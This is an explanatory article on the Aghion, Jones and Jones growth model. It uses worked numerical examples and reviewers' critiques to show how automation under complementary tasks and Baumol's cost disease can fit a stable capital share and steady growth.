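# Automation, Baumol's Cost Disease and Balanced Growth in the Aghion, Jones and Jones Model

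## Why did earlier models of automation clash with steady growth?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines, and economists have modelled it mathematically since the early 1960s. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) extend that work to AI. They treat AI as the latest stage of a process at least 200 years old, running from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to the computer chip, so they can check their assumptions against past growth. The paper began as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, and became a book chapter in 2019. It covers research, the organisation of firms and the possibility of explosive growth, but it starts with a model of how an economy makes goods and services as machines take over more of the work.

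For most of the 20th century, neither the capital owners' share of national income nor the growth rate rose in the United States. One would expect both to have risen if machines have been taking over work for two centuries. Machines belong to the owners of capital, so the owners' share should grow as machines do more of the work. Growth should also speed up, because an economy can add machines without limit but cannot do the same with workers.

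A task is one of the many steps or goods that an economy combines to make its total output, such as ploughing a field or reading an X-ray. Aghion and colleagues use the word sometimes for a stage of production and sometimes for a whole product. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings and other equipment, and it grows when investment exceeds what wears out. The capital share is the fraction of total income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the rest, which goes to workers.

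### The Kaldor facts

The idea that growth is steady in these respects goes back to Nicholas Kaldor, who in 1961 proposed a list of "stylized facts" as a starting point for theory. In the modern version of the list, the growth rates of output per worker and capital per worker have no trend. Neither do the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output and the capital share. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, report that economists still consider matching these facts a minimum requirement for a credible growth model.

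The last three items are linked arithmetically, because the capital share equals the return on capital multiplied by the ratio of capital to output. In the post-war US data of Herrendorf and colleagues, the trend lines show a gross return of 11.1% a year and a capital stock worth 2.89 years of GDP. Multiplying the two gives a capital share of about 32%, which matches the labour share of 68% in the same data.

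Kaldor presented no systematic evidence. He drew his patterns from other people's scattered findings about the world before 1950. Herrendorf and colleagues checked these patterns against postwar US and British data and found that they held as a first approximation, with some exceptions. Growth per worker has been slower in both countries since the 1970s. British capital has risen relative to output, mainly because houses became so expensive. The US labour share has fallen since 1990, while the British share dipped in the 1970s and 1980s and then returned to about two thirds.

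Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, found that US GDP per person grew by around 2% a year for nearly 150 years, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in constant prices. Average growth rose only slightly, from 1.76% a year between 1870 and 1929 to 2.23% between 1929 and 2007, despite electrification, the tractor and the computer. The capital share averaged 34.2% between 1948 and 2000.

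The capital and labour shares were stable in the 20th century but have shifted since. By 2012 the capital share in Jones's data had reached 38.7%, and the labour share has kept falling since then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share at 53.0% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that starts in 1947. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve gave the post-war range as 60% to 65% and dated the decline from 2001. A theory of automation therefore has to allow for a long period of stable shares and perhaps also for its end.

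### Zeira's model

Aghion and colleagues start from a model that Joseph Zeira developed in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) to explain why income differences between countries are so large and last so long. In the model, innovations save labour but require more capital, so a firm gains from them only where wages are high enough. Only productive countries adopt the machines, which widens the existing gap.

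Aghion and colleagues keep the treatment of tasks and drop most of the rest. In their simplified version, total output Y is a product of the amounts X of n different tasks:

Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ

A stands for general productivity, which raises the output from all tasks alike. Each exponent is the weight of its task, and the weights add up to one. If α₁ is 0.1, then 1% more of the first task raises total output by about 0.1%. A worker produces one unit of a task that is not yet automated, and one unit of capital can replace the worker once the task is automated.

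This multiplicative form, called Cobb-Douglas, makes the strong assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how readily one task can stand in for another. If one task's output becomes 1% cheaper relative to another's, buyers increase the relative quantity they use by roughly σ%. When σ is 1, the larger quantity cancels the lower price, so the task's share of total spending stays equal to its weight however cheap it becomes. When σ is below 1, quantities respond less than prices do, so a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending. Such tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one does not make up for scarcity of another.

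With spending shares fixed, it is simple to work out where capital and labour go. Suppose there are ten tasks of equal weight and machines do three of them. The best arrangement gives each of the three a third of the capital and each of the other seven a seventh of the workers. Putting these amounts back into the formula, and doing the same for any other set of weights, collapses the long product into

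Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where K is total capital, L is total labour and α is the combined weight of the automated tasks, 0.3 in the example. (A constant also appears, but for a given α it affects only the level of output and not its growth.)

α is also the capital share. Buyers spend a fraction α of all income on the output of automated tasks. Those tasks use only capital, so under competition all of that money goes to capital owners. Automating another task of weight 0.1 moves a tenth of national income from workers to capital owners.

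The growth rate takes one more step. Output per worker, y, equals A times capital per worker raised to the power α, so its growth rate is the growth rate of A, written g, plus α times the growth rate of capital per worker. Aghion and colleagues assume that the economy invests a constant fraction of its output. In the long run capital and output must then grow at the same rate. If capital ran ahead of output, new investment would shrink relative to the existing stock and wear would eat up more of it, until capital slowed down again. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

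growth of y = g + α × (growth of y), and so growth of y = g / (1−α)

The division by 1−α reflects a feedback through investment. A 1% rise in productivity raises output by 1%, and the extra investment eventually raises the capital stock by 1% too. That capital raises output by a further α%, which leads to more investment, and so on. The successive gains shrink more slowly when more of the economy runs on capital (a higher α), and they add up to 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1−α) percent.

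If general productivity grows at 1% a year, an economy's long-run growth rate is 1.5% when α is one third, 2% when it is one half, and 4% when it is three quarters. Output per worker doubles in about 46 years at 1.5% growth and about 17 years at 4%. These figures compare economies with different constant values of α and do not describe the transition between them. More automation means a higher capital share and faster growth, but the Kaldor facts show no trend in either.

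The prediction about the capital share is harder to explain away than the one about growth. The growth formula holds g fixed as α rises, but growth in general productivity could slow by just enough to hide the effect of automation, although that would be a coincidence. Such a slowdown could not hide automation's effect on the capital share, which in this model equals the weight of the automated tasks. A capital share of about a third throughout the second half of the 20th century would mean that automation, measured by weight, made no net progress over those decades.

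In *Automation and Unemployment*, Nakamura and Zeira (2018) acknowledge two shortcomings of Zeira's 1998 model. The labour share goes to zero in the long run, and the Solow residual, the part of growth not explained by additions to capital and labour, is zero, whereas in the data it is large. The simplified version avoids the second shortcoming by assuming that A grows, but keeps the first.

### New tasks for old

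One way to reconcile automation with steady growth is to let the list of tasks change. In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) suppose that research can either automate an existing task or invent a new one that at first only people can do. New tasks replace the oldest ones, so the total number stays the same. If 34 of 100 equally weighted tasks are automated and machines take over ten more, the number rises to 44. It returns to 34 if ten new labour tasks then replace the ten oldest tasks, all of which were automated. Automation can continue this way indefinitely while α, and with it the capital share and the growth rate, stays constant.

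Acemoglu and Restrepo offer a reason why the two kinds of invention might keep pace without relying on luck. Automation makes it cheaper to produce with labour, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent tasks that use people. An economy that has automated too fast therefore tends to move back towards balance. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up doing every task in their model. In *The Race between man and machine*, a later summary for general readers, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) call the pull towards balance powerful but say that nothing guarantees it will be strong enough.

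*On the Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Growth and Employment*, a survey that draws on the work of Aghion and colleagues, points out that this explanation of the constant capital share relies entirely on the continuous arrival of new labour-intensive tasks. If these stop arriving, α rises again and the conflict with the Kaldor facts returns. Nakamura and Zeira also use new tasks to keep the labour share above zero, but in their model old tasks are not retired. They find that firms will take up every new task only if σ is greater than 1. When tasks are complements, each new task is one more that the economy cannot do without, so spreading resources over more tasks brings no gain.

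### Baumol's cost disease

The other solution keeps the list of tasks as it is and drops the assumption that σ equals 1. It builds on an older argument about why some things keep getting more expensive. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) divided the economy into activities in which output per hour rises year after year and activities in which it hardly can. Baumol thought the difference depended on the role of labour. People who buy an air conditioner do not know or care how many hours went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting the hours. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product itself. A half-hour horn quintet requires two and a half hours of labour from its five players, and audiences would not want that reduced.

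Wages link the two sectors because, over the long run, workers will not stay in jobs whose pay keeps falling behind. If productivity and wages in manufacturing both rise by 2% a year, the labour cost of an air conditioner stays the same. Musicians' pay must roughly keep up, but they play no more quintets per hour, so the cost of a performance rises by about 2% a year without limit. This rise, known as the cost disease, comes from progress elsewhere in the economy and occurs however the orchestra is managed.

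The economy's response depends on demand. Baumol first assumed that spending on the two sectors stays in a fixed proportion, which is the Cobb-Douglas assumption again. The slow sector's output then shrinks relative to the other's, as happened with hand-made furniture and the running of stately homes. He then considered the case where people keep demanding the two outputs in the same proportion as before, which is closer to how they treat education.

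In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers, each of whom can produce one unit of goods or one unit of care, and people use the two in equal amounts. Fifty workers make goods and fifty provide care, so output is 50 units of each. If productivity in goods rises tenfold, keeping the amounts equal requires ten times as many workers in care as in goods. About 91 workers then provide care and about 9 make goods, and output of each rises by 82%, to about 91 units. A second tenfold improvement would raise it only to about 99, and no improvement in goods alone could lift it above 100. Since wages are equal and labour is the only cost, the first improvement also raises care's share of spending from 50% to about 91%.

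Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, the same tenfold improvement in goods productivity would have left fifty workers in each sector, multiplied the output of goods by ten and multiplied total output by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Each further tenfold improvement would raise total output by the same factor, no matter how many came before.

With fixed proportions, Baumol proved that growth tends to zero. If goods productivity rises by 2% a year, the example economy grows at 1% at first, but its growth has fallen below 0.2% by the time the tenfold improvement is complete, after about 115 years. Zeira's assumption about demand is the opposite extreme and makes growth too fast as automation proceeds. The steady growth in the historical record lies somewhere between these two results.

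Baumol's model leaves out every cost except labour, so it cannot explain how income is divided between capital owners and workers. It also treats the division of activities into those with fast and slow productivity growth as a permanent feature of their technology. Aghion and colleagues add capital and suggest that automation makes the fast sectors fast, so a task remains slow only until machines can do it.

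## How does the model join automation to Baumol's cost disease?

Aghion and colleagues keep Zeira's idea that machines take over tasks one after another, but they set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1. Total output is

Y = A [ ∫₀¹ Xᵢ^ρ di ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

where Xᵢ is the amount of task i. The exponent ρ is another way of writing the elasticity, because σ = 1/(1−ρ). A ρ of −1 means that σ is 0.5. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1, which is Zeira's case. A very negative ρ brings σ close to 0, which is Baumol's case of fixed proportions.

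The formula is a kind of average. Tasks are indexed from 0 to 1, so the integral is the average of X^ρ across all tasks, and the outer exponent undoes the inner one. When ρ is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which is pulled toward the smaller values. If X is 8 for half the tasks and 2 for the other half, the ordinary average is 5 but the harmonic mean is 3.2.

Aghion and colleagues call this a "weak link" production function because the scarcest tasks limit total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) extend the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and point out that even infinite output of some tasks would leave total output finite. If output of the plentiful half of the tasks rose from 8 units towards infinity, total output would rise only from 3.2 towards 4.

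### The assumptions

The tasks form a continuum of infinitely many, each negligibly small, so the fraction automated, β, can rise smoothly. Because all tasks have the same weight and σ is the same between any two of them, β is all one needs to know about which tasks machines do. The list of tasks never changes, which rules out the invention of new work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defends a fixed list by defining tasks very finely. For instance, the new job of writing prompts for AI systems consists of steps people took long before, such as reading an output and deciding whether to try again.

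As in Zeira's model, one unit of labour produces one unit of a task until capital takes the task over. Aghion and colleagues admit that this division is stark, and mention an alternative in which every good uses both inputs and automation increases the weight of capital. In their main version, machines get better at the tasks they already do only through general productivity A. Jones and Tonetti relax this by giving capital and labour separate productivities in each task. Firms in their model automate a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than labour.

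In the model, the number of workers is fixed while capital grows through investment, so labour eventually becomes scarce. Seth Benzell, who reviewed the work of Aghion and colleagues for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, recalls a saying that you can always have more capital per person but never more people per person.

The model sets investment at a constant fraction of output instead of deriving it from people's saving decisions. Benzell considers this the model's main weakness. In his own work, young people save out of their wages and old people spend, so automation that moves income from wages to capital can reduce saving so much that later generations end up poorer. The same shift could instead increase saving. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites evidence that people who live mainly on wages currently save less than people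 who live mainly on capital income.

Every automated task receives the same amount of capital, and every non-automated task receives the same amount of labour. Aghion and colleagues state this as an assumption, but Korinek and Suh derive it from the symmetry of the tasks. Each extra unit of a task adds less to output than the one before, so if one automated task had more capital than another, moving some capital from the first to the second would raise output.

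The model takes automation as given. The modeller chooses the path of β, and neither wages nor research spending affects it, so the model cannot explain why automation speeds up or slows down. Aghion and colleagues say that they lack the knowledge to specify how research leads to automation, and Benzell thinks they were right to stop there. Trammell and Korinek describe one link that the model leaves out. If machines that do human work can be built at some cost, they argue, rising wages will eventually make them worth building.

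### From tasks to output and income

With these assumptions the integral reduces to two terms. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets K/β units of capital. Each of the others gets L/(1−β) units of labour. Averaging over the two groups gives

Y = A [ β (K/β)^ρ + (1−β) (L/(1−β))^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

and collecting the powers of β and 1−β gives

Y = A [ β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

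Under competition, each unit of capital earns what the last unit adds to output, and the same goes for labour. Working this out by differentiation shows that income divides in proportion to the two terms in the brackets. The first term's fraction of the sum is the capital share and the second term's fraction is the labour share. Dividing one by the other gives

capital share / labour share = (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

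(The working paper by Aghion and colleagues has a misprint in its formula for the labour share, with β where 1−β belongs. Jones has corrected it in the margin of a copy of the published chapter. In the example below, after automation but before capital grows, the misprinted formula would give workers 144% of national income.)

### The race between automation and capital

The first factor in the formula rises with β, which is Zeira's effect, while the second falls as capital per worker grows, because ρ is negative.

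The second force works through prices. More capital raises the output of every automated task, so those tasks become cheaper relative to the ones people do. When σ is below 1, their share of spending then falls, as it does for manufactured goods in Baumol's argument.

In this example, ρ is −1, A is 1 and there is one unit of labour. Machines do half the tasks, using 4 units of capital. Each automated task then gets 8 units of capital and each remaining task gets 2 units of labour, so output is 3.2, the harmonic mean calculated above. Machines next take over another tenth of all tasks while capital stays the same. After that, capital grows to 9.

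| | β | K | Output | Capital share | Wage | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 4 | 3.2 | 20% | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| After automation | 0.6 | 4 | 4.0 | 36% | 2.56 | 0.36 |
| After capital growth | 0.6 | 9 | 5.0 | 20% | 4.00 | 0.11 |

Automation raises output by 0.8 and leaves the wage unchanged, so all of the gain goes to capital owners, whose income rises from 0.64 to 1.44. When capital then grows, output rises by another 1.0, but the wage rises by 1.44. Capital owners' income falls from 1.44 to 1.00 even though they have more than twice as many machines, because the return on each machine falls by more than two thirds.

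Over the two steps together, output and the wage both rise by 56%, and the capital share ends where it began. The share of all spending that goes to the 40% of tasks people still do rises from 64% to 80%, while the share that goes to the tasks machines did from the start falls from 20% to about 17%. This is the cost disease, with the fast sector's progress coming from automation and the capital behind it. Aghion and colleagues suggest that agriculture and manufacturing may have shrunk as a share of GDP in this way.

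The capital share returns to exactly 20% only because capital grows by the right amount. If automation multiplies β/(1−β) by some factor m, K/L must grow by a factor of m^(1/(1−σ)) to leave the shares unchanged. In the example m is 1.5 and σ is 0.5, so capital has to grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. The factor would be about 7.6 if σ were 0.8, and about 1.7 if σ were 0.2. The less easily tasks replace one another, the less extra capital it takes to cancel the effect of automation on the shares.

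The model so far does not determine which force is stronger. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on how automation comes about. Farboodi, Koh and Xia study that question in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where automation is determined within the model. They find the same two forces, and in one of their cases automation is the stronger force and the capital share grows even though tasks are complements.

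### Why automation acts like extra labour

Economists often classify technical change by the input it seems to multiply. Labour-augmenting change acts as if there were more workers, and capital-augmenting change acts as if there were more machines. One would expect automation to be capital-augmenting, but Aghion and colleagues show that with ρ below 0 it is not. They rewrite the production function as

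Y = A [ (BK)^ρ + (CL)^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where B = β^((1−ρ)/ρ) and C = (1−β)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

When ρ is negative, both exponents are negative, so a rise in β lowers B and raises C. With ρ at −1, B is 1/β² and C is 1/(1−β)². Increasing β from 0.5 to 0.6 then lowers B from 4 to about 2.8 and raises C from 4 to 6.25, which has the same effect on output as losing 31% of the capital stock and gaining 56% more workers.

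To see why, suppose that A equals 1 and the tasks people do are available without limit. Only the automated tasks would then constrain output, which would be BK. Automation spreads the same machines over more tasks, so each task gets less capital and output falls. If instead the automated tasks were available without limit, output would be CL. Automation would then leave the same workers with fewer tasks, so each task would get more labour and output would rise.

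The result reverses when ρ is between 0 and 1, so that tasks are substitutes. The economy can then produce without any particular task, and BK is what it would produce if people did no work. Spreading capital over more tasks now raises output, because the first units of each task are the most valuable. With ρ at 0.5, B equals β and C equals 1−β, so the same increase in β from 0.5 to 0.6 raises B by 20% and lowers C by 20%. In both cases, automation lets capital do more tasks but leaves less of it for each. The first effect is stronger when tasks are substitutes, and the second is stronger when they are complements.

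Philip Trammell, the other reviewer of the paper for The Unjournal, considers this a brilliant insight in its own right. Growth theorists usually represent technical progress as labour-augmenting because that fits the Kaldor facts. Taken literally, this representation suggests that people work ever faster beside machines that never change, which Trammell calls absurd. In this model, the same mathematical term grows because machines take over tasks, even if the workers do not change.

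US data show a similar pattern. Jones and Tonetti calculate that between 1950 and 2023 the labour-augmenting term for private business rose by 2.3% a year, while the capital-augmenting term fell by 1.0% a year. Automation would produce this pattern if tasks are complements, but other changes also affect both terms. In agriculture and computer manufacturing the capital-augmenting term rose, perhaps because machines or general productivity improved fast enough to outweigh the effect of spreading capital over more tasks.

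Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, argue that no combination of factor-augmenting improvements can represent automation. This conflicts less with the result above than it seems to, because a fall in B is not an improvement. Their objection does apply to treating automation as only labour-augmenting. In the example, 56% more effective labour alone would raise the wage from 2.56 to 3.23, but the loss of effective capital brings it back to 2.56.

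### When automation raises output

Automation can also go too far for the capital available. It raises output only if

K/β > L/(1−β)

meaning that each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour. Automating one more task then replaces a scarce input with a plentiful one. With 4 units of capital and one of labour, the condition holds until β reaches 0.8. At that point every task gets 5 units of its input and output is 5. Beyond it, the formula makes output fall, to about 4.7 at β = 0.9, because too little capital has to cover too many tasks. Aghion and colleagues assume that the economy stays on the right side of the condition, which Jones's notes extend to substitutes as well.

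No firm would use a machine where a worker was cheaper, so Korinek and Suh let people do automated tasks too. Once β passes the threshold, some workers move into tasks that machines could do, and every task still gets 5 units of input. Output becomes A(K+L), the wage equals the return on capital, and further automation changes nothing. The threshold is (K/L)/(1+K/L), which again gives 0.8 in the example. It does not depend on σ, so beyond this point even very strong complementarity between tasks does not keep wages above the return on capital.

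Wages start to fall well before the threshold. Korinek and Suh show that when capital is fixed, automation first raises the wage and then lowers it. Automation helps workers by making the economy more productive, but it also crowds them into fewer tasks, which reduces the value of an extra worker. In the example, the wage peaks at about 2.62 when β is near 0.55, then falls back to 2.56 at β = 0.6 and to 1 at β = 0.8. The wage appears unchanged in the table because the two points being compared lie on either side of this peak.

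The wage can fall much more steeply. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and σ is 0.2. The wage rises until machines do about 83% of tasks, then falls by about 85% by the time they do 91%. More capital postpones the decline. In the earlier example, having 9 units of capital instead of 4 moves the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. Whether an economy reaches the threshold depends on how quickly it accumulates capital compared with how quickly it automates.

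## When does the model give steady growth and a stable capital share?

Balanced growth means output and capital grow at the same constant rate while income shares stay constant. In 1961 Hirofumi Uzawa proved that, unless σ equals 1, an economy can grow this way only if technical change is purely labour-augmenting on net. In the notation above, C may grow but B must stay constant.

With A set to 1, the capital share in this production function equals (BK/Y)^ρ. Balanced growth keeps K/Y constant, so the share can stay constant only if B does too. The exception is the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is 1 and ρ is 0, so the share does not depend on B.

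Automation raises C, as balanced growth requires, but it also lowers B. The fall in B eventually levels off because β can't exceed 1. With ρ at −1, raising β from 0.98 to 1 lowers B by only 4%, compared with 31% when β rises from 0.5 to 0.6. C can rise without limit because the fraction of tasks left to people can keep halving.

### Automating a constant fraction of what remains

In the main case that Aghion and colleagues study, A is constant, so automation is the only technical change. Each year machines take over a fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. If θ is 1%, machines gain 1% of all tasks in the first year but only 0.5% a year once they do half of them. β approaches 1 without reaching it, and C grows at a constant rate. In the long run output grows at that rate too:

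g = θ(1−ρ)/(−ρ), which is the same as θ/(1−σ)

Part of this growth comes from concentrating labour on fewer tasks. The number of tasks done by the same workers shrinks at the rate θ, so the output of each remaining task grows at θ. The rest of the growth, θ/(−ρ), comes from having fewer scarce tasks to lower the average. With ρ at −1 and θ at 1%, each part contributes 1 percentage point, so growth is 2% a year.

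The capital share follows from investment. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ. Setting this equal to g gives K/Y = s/(g+δ). B is 1 in the limit, so

long-run capital share = (s/(g+δ))^ρ

Aghion and colleagues illustrate the result with a 500-year simulation in which growth is about 2% and the capital share approaches a third. Setting ρ at −1, θ at 1%, s at 21% and δ at 5% reproduces these figures. Capital is then worth three years of output (0.21/0.07), close to the 2.89 years in the post-war US data, and its share of income is 3^(−1), or one third. By year 500, people do less than 1% of the tasks but earn two thirds of all income.

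The economy takes a long time to reach steady growth and a stable capital share. If it starts with no automation, the capital share in this example is about 13% after 100 years and 25% after 200. Growth is much steadier, dipping to about 1.8% before returning to 2%. If machines already do 90% of tasks, the capital share rises only from about 27% to 29% over the next 50 years. If they do 60%, it rises from about 12% to 19%. The model therefore gives a roughly flat capital share over half a century only when automation is already far advanced.

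In Aghion and colleagues' formulas, spending on a task drops sharply when machines take it over, by about 95% in year 200 of the example. After that, each automated task receives K/β units of capital. In the long run this amount grows at the same rate as GDP, so the task's share of spending stops falling. Their claim that sectors automated early, such as agriculture, keep shrinking as a share of GDP along this path therefore doesn't follow from the formulas. A continuing decline needs another force, such as better machines.

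The constant θ is also an assumption. In *Data-Driven Automation*, where firms' accumulated data drives automation, the fraction of tasks left to labour eventually falls as a power of time, which is slower than any constant percentage rate. If that fraction fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, θ would be 1% in year 100 and 0.5% in year 200. Growth would then fade away in the Aghion, Jones and Jones model, but it does not in *Data-Driven Automation*, because data also makes machines better at the tasks they already do. Once capital can accumulate, growth there is explosive, although wages stagnate in the long run.

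### When capital cannot keep up

The limiting share of one third also depends on θ being low enough. Aghion and colleagues mention this in a footnote and credit Pascual Restrepo with working it out. If θ is too high relative to investment, the capital share tends to 100% and the economy becomes an AK economy, in which output is proportional to capital because labour no longer limits it.

The threshold is easy to find. However productive the labour tasks become, output cannot exceed BK, which tends to K. Since Y/K is then at most 1, capital can grow no faster than s − δ, or 16% a year in the example. The limit that labour sets on output, CL, grows at θ/(1−σ). If that is more than 16%, capital falls behind and the automated tasks become the weak link. The threshold is therefore

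θ = (s − δ)(1 − σ)

which is 8% a year here. People's remaining tasks would halve about every nine years, compared with every 69 years when θ is 1%. Stronger complementarity raises the threshold, to 12.8% if σ is 0.2, and weaker complementarity lowers it, to 3.2% if σ is 0.8.

The table gives the long-run outcomes for different values of θ, with everything else as before.

| θ | Output growth | Wage growth | Capital share | Gross return on capital |
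|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 11% |
| 4% | 8% | 8% | 62% | 38% |
| 8% | 16% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 16% | 8% | 100% | 100% |

Up to the threshold, faster automation raises output growth and wage growth equally. Beyond it, faster automation leaves output growth at 16% and lowers wage growth, because each further task that machines take over crowds workers into fewer tasks without adding to growth. Wages can therefore rise fast even as the labour share tends to zero, as long as output rises faster.

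*Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) uses the same path of automation but lets people choose how much to save and how many hours to work. It divides the population into capitalists and workers, who differ only in their cost of holding capital. Here too, the labour share settles above zero if automation is slower than a critical rate. If automation is faster, all national income eventually goes to capital owners, which the paper calls capital dominance. Workers' consumption also grows more slowly above the critical rate, much as wages do in the table.

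In Bond and Kremens's first rough calibration, US automation is too slow to bring about capital dominance. This result is only as reliable as Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimates of how much AI would automate over ten years, which the calibration uses. Bond and Kremens also compare two remedies for capital dominance, taxing capital to pay for a basic income and slowing automation. Both reduce growth, but they find that the tax helps workers more.

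Letting people choose their saving partly answers Benzell's objection to a constant investment rate. He argues that neither of the usual theories of saving gives good grounds for such a rate. In models with a single household that lives forever, saving adjusts until the return on capital is constant in the long run, while in models with overlapping generations, saving depends on who earns the income. The table shows the problem, because people would be unlikely to keep saving exactly 21% of income whether capital returned 11% a year or 100%.

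Bond and Kremens's work suggests that the stable labour share does not depend on a fixed saving rate, at least when savers live forever. Benzell's overlapping generations are a harder case for the model. If automation shifts income away from young savers and the saving rate s falls from 21% to 14%, capital is worth two years of output instead of three, and the capital share rises from a third to a half. Growth returns to 2%, but output ends up 25% below its former path, and the threshold for θ drops from 8% to 4.5%. The higher capital share could then reduce saving again, a feedback the original model leaves out. In a 2023 reply, Aghion and colleagues said they agreed with all of their two reviewers' points.

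### Constant shares with accelerating growth

Aghion and colleagues also ask what it would take to keep the capital share constant from the start and not just in the limit. The two forces in the race between automation and capital must then cancel at every date, which requires

growth rate of β = (1−β)(1−σ) × growth rate of capital per worker

Suppose σ is 0.5 and capital per worker grows at 4% a year. To keep the capital share constant, β must then grow by exactly 1% a year when it is 0.5 and by 0.4% a year when it is 0.8. Aghion and colleagues call this a knife-edge condition, and nothing in the model ensures that automation meets it.

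They simulate such a path for 150 years, with A growing at 2% a year, and find that growth keeps accelerating. With a fixed number of workers and constant shares, the growth rates must satisfy

g_Y = g_A + β g_K

If capital and output grew at the same rate, this would give g_Y = g_A/(1−β), which is Zeira's growth formula with β in place of the capital share. With g_A = 2%, growth would be 4% when machines do half the tasks and 5% when they do 60%. The capital share no longer rises, but growth would still accelerate as more tasks are automated, which is the problem that made Zeira's model hard to reconcile with the Kaldor facts.

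If g_A is zero, output grows at β times the rate of capital, so the two can grow at the same rate only if β is 1 or neither grows. The main case approaches the first outcome as β tends to 1. If the capital share instead stays constant while people still do a substantial fraction of the tasks, the economy ends up with no growth.

The simulation halts automation after year 150. Capital's contribution to growth then drops from β times its growth rate to the capital share times its growth rate. Labour then becomes ever scarcer relative to capital, and growth tends back to the 2% that comes from A.

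### Automation in bursts

The last simulation is meant to resemble recent US experience, in which the capital share has been high and growth slow. A constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year for 30 years, then automation stops for 30 years before resuming. A grows at 0.4% a year throughout. The capital share rises during periods of automation and falls during the pauses. Aghion and colleagues point to year 100, ten years into a pause, when growth has already slowed but the capital share is still high from the preceding period of automation.

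When automation stops, growth slows immediately because newly automated tasks no longer add to it, while capital's share of income changes only gradually. If the capital share is a third and capital is growing at 2% a year, growth drops to about 1.1%, with 0.4 percentage points from A and 0.7 from capital, and then drifts towards 0.4%.

Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that different parameter values produce a wide range of outcomes, including a capital share that ends up higher than in year 100 instead of lower. Trammell calls the exercise rather ad hoc and finds it unsurprising that an economy fluctuates when the modeller makes automation fluctuate. The simulation shows that a high capital share and slow growth can coincide in this model, but the match with US data is weak evidence for the model because the modeller has so much freedom to choose the inputs.

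Trammell also thinks the simulation corrects a result that did not need correcting. In the main case, the capital share rises over time towards a limit below 100%, and he considers this a strength because the actual capital share has risen both recently and over the longer run. The economist Thomas Piketty documented that rise along with a rise in capital relative to output. In a standard production function without automation, the two can rise together only if capital and labour are substitutes, so Piketty concluded that they are, despite considerable evidence that they are complements.

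With automation, the capital share and the capital-output ratio can rise together even when σ is below 1. When ρ is −1, the capital share is β²/(K/Y). If capital rises from 2.5 to 2.8 years of output while β stays at 0.8, the share falls from 26% to 23%. If β instead rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the share rises to 29%. Trammell's argument is persuasive for the period since 2000, but less so for the preceding half-century, when the US capital share had little trend.

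### Adding better machines

Aghion and colleagues admit a gap in their main result, which requires automation to be the only form of technical change. If A also grows steadily, the automated tasks become so cheap that the capital share tends to zero. Yet farmers went from the plough to the tractor, the combine harvester and then GPS tracking, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital productivity has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than labour and general productivity together.

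Aghion and colleagues suggest a solution. If A improves only capital, the capital-augmenting term becomes A × B, which stays constant when machines improve exactly as fast as automation dilutes them. They concede that this looks like another knife-edge condition, but they point to a model by Gene Grossman and colleagues in which a similar result arises because it is optimal. They leave the question to future research.

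Benjamin Jones, one of the three original authors, took it up with Xiaojie Liu. Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, let capital advance in two ways: machines take over new tasks, and they get better at the tasks they already do. The tasks are again complements, and workers' own productivity never changes. The capital share reduces to

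capital share = β/Z

where Z is an index of how good machines are across all the automated tasks. If β is 0.6 and Z is 1.8, the share is one third. When β rises by 10%, to 0.66, Z must rise by 10% as well, to 1.98, to keep it there.

Balanced growth requires β and Z to grow at the same rate and the fraction of tasks left to people to shrink at a constant rate θ. Growth is then θ(1−ρ)/(−ρ), the same formula as before. But the capital-augmenting term now depends on β/Z, so it is constant from the start, whereas in the original model it approaches a constant only as β nears 1. Uzawa's condition holds even though every innovation improves capital. Spending on any one automated task also keeps falling as its machines improve, so agriculture can keep shrinking as a share of GDP.

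Whether β and Z would move together depends on what happens in individual tasks. Jones and Liu give an example in which machines in existing tasks improve at a steady average rate, while each newly automated task starts with machines whose quality is proportional to 1−β, so tasks automated later start with worse machines. They justify this by supposing that firms automate the easy tasks first, and that rising wages later make even mediocre machines worth using.

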